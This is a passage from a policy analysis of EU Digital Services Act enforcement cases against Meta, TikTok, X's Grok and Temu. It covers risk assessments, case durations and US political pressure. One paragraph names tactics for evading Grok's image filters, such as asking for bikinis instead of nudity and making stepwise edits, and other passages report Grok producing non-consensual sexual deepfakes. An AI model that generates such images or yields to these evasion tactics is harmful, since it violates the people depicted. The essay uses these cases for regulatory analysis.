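In one of the Meta cases, the Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not done enough to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, reports that the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". In the Commission's view, Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many young children used its services or how vulnerable they were. The same objection would apply to a chatbot provider that counted children by the ages they gave at sign-up. The provider should compare that count with independent surveys and read the published research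 on conversations that have gone badly wrong.

In its preliminary findings of 3 December 2026 on scam adverts, the European Commission found that Meta had not sufficiently assessed specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures claiming to have made money from an investment. It also objected that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

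People who misuse chatbots also have favourite tactics. They may ask for a bikini when the filter blocks nudity, or use several small edits to reach a forbidden picture. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting around Grok's restrictions circulate openly. An assessment that mentioned only "attempts to evade safeguards" would probably be inadequate. X could try every method in those guides after each update, record which worked, and describe in its next report what it had changed.

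### Harm that builds up gradually

TikTok's For You feed shows videos based on what the user has watched before. On 6 November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of "rabbit holes". According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed may keep showing someone videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and the repetition can damage their mental health.

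*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) finds several weaknesses in TikTok's 2025 risk assessment that a chatbot provider could easily repeat. TikTok grouped rabbit holes with excessive use and dangerous challenges in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which it rated as a whole. It rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The assessment gave little information about what the feed showed people after a first video, so readers could not tell how much rabbit holes had contributed to either rating.

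TikTok's main safeguard spaces out similar videos that are allowed individually but may be harmful in a long series. But its evidence that the remaining risk was medium included the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Isola points out that removals cannot show whether the spacing works, because the spacing applies to videos that TikTok does not remove. TikTok also did not say in the report how many similar videos in a row were too many.

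Long conversations with a chatbot raise the same problem, since the messages that make a lonely user dependent may each look harmless. A provider that used the number of blocked replies as evidence that its chatbot was safe for such users would be repeating TikTok's mistake. Providers should follow conversations over weeks and measure, for example, whether the chatbot becomes more or less likely to suggest talking to a friend. They should also rate this risk separately from the risk of a single dangerous answer, because a safeguard against one may not reduce the other.

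These cases make a bad assessment much easier to recognise, though none of them sets an acceptable failure rate. Under the standard in the Temu decision alone, an assessment that leaves out a platform's own chatbot would have little chance of being found adequate.

### How long the cases take

The Commission moved quickly at the start of the Grok case. The table gives a delay before proceedings only for Grok, because most other harms have no clear start date. The other figures come from the dates on the Commission's list and in its announcement about Meta, and run to 5 December 2026.

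| Case | Harm to proceedings | Proceedings to preliminary findings | Proceedings to final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images on X | 28 days | None after 313 days | None |
| X's blue ticks, advertising records and data access | Unclear | 207 days | 718 days |
| Temu's illegal products | Unclear | 270 days | 574 days |
| AliExpress's illegal products | Unclear | 461 days | 858 days |
| Meta's scam adverts | Unclear | 947 days | None |
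| TikTok's rabbit holes | Unclear | 991 days | None |

The shortest time between preliminary findings and a fine was 304 days, in the Temu case. If the Commission issued preliminary findings on Grok now and took the same time to decide, its decision would come in October 2027. By then, a chatbot that changed every two weeks would have gone through about 44 versions since the proceedings opened.

Investigations take time partly because the company has the right to read the evidence and reply. The Commission must also consult the European Board for Digital Services, and its final decision has to withstand a challenge in court. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Commission can reach a result sooner by accepting commitments from the company, as it did with TikTok Lite in 105 days.

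The delay also makes evidence about a chatbot harder to obtain, because investigators may need to rerun a version that the company replaced two years earlier. If X kept only emails about the launch, investigators could learn what managers knew, but could not measure how often that version complied with requests to undress people in images.

### Pressure from the United States

The US government opposes how the Commission enforces the DSA, and its officials have called the law a form of censorship. On the day the Grok case opened, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that the case risked "another wave of criticism from the White House". Nolan (2026) similarly warned in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* that Ofcom's case in Britain could start a dispute with the US over free speech.

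X has since asked the EU's General Court to overturn the €120 million transparency fine it received in December 2025. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in the case. Brett Shumate, a senior official at the department, accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That argument is hard to make for X because it runs its European service through an Irish company and has a large EU audience. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court.

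The challenge does not directly concern Grok, but a broad ruling on the Commission's authority, or a ruling on how it calculates fines, could affect the Grok case. The General Court has so far rejected challenges from Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat, but those companies were disputing their designations.

Vergnolle describes "intense pressure" from the US to scale back enforcement, and it is reasonable to suspect that this has slowed the Grok case. The Commission promised to prioritize the case, yet it has already taken longer to reach preliminary findings than it did in the Temu case or the first X case. The fines could add to the suspicion, since the Chinese platforms Temu and AliExpress account for €750 million of the €870 million that the Commission has imposed under the DSA.

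The Commission's other actions suggest that it does not go easier on American companies. In 2026 it issued several sets of preliminary findings against Meta and designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, all of them American. It also took far longer over Meta's scam adverts and the rabbit holes on TikTok, which has Chinese origins, than it has so far taken over Grok. The marketplace cases may simply have been easier, because a laboratory can establish that a charger is unsafe.

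The Commission also has more work than it used to. In November 2024, the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024) counted formal proceedings against five very large platforms. Two years later, the Commission had opened proceedings against 12 companies, according to its own list. A spokesman told reporters in September that "nothing will change because of a DSA case" in relations with Washington. Officials would probably say this whether or not they were under pressure. The public dates don't establish why the Grok case was delayed, and a full explanation would require the Commission's internal records.

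### Whether an open case is enough

A defender of the Commission could argue that the final decision matters less than it seems, because companies often change their behaviour as soon as a regulator takes an interest. There is good evidence for this. TikTok suspended its Lite rewards two days after the Commission opened proceedings. X corrected its age checks when Ofcom complained, and it restricted Grok's image editing before either regulator had ruled. By September 2026, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, X had tightened its controls on Grok, although child abuse material from users was still appearing on the platform.

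It is hard to know how much of X's change was due to the Commission. X announced both January restrictions before the Commission opened its case, but after the order to keep documents. By then the company also faced pressure from Ofcom, blocks in two countries and worldwide public anger. Investors may have added to the pressure later. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

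The changes were also incomplete. Clubic reported that in June 2026, five months after X's announcements, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's separate website, including images of celebrities and an American politician. It is unclear whether X's DSA duties cover that website, so X could improve the part of Grok that the Commission was certainly watching and leave a similar problem elsewhere.

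Meta is a stronger counterexample. The Commission opened proceedings against it in April 2024, so three of Meta's first four annual risk assessments were due while the case was under way. If the Commission's preliminary findings are right, the risk from scam adverts hardly changed during that time. An investigation seems to work fastest when the company can remove a single embarrassing feature. It may achieve much less when the harm comes from something profitable, such as advertising or perhaps chatbot design that keeps people talking.

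When one company quietly backs down, the others also get little guidance. X's restrictions did not settle whether Grok's website is a related system, or whether a one-click image editor needs an ad hoc assessment before launch. Meta and Snap must answer similar questions whenever they add a tool to their chatbots, and OpenAI will from January 2027.
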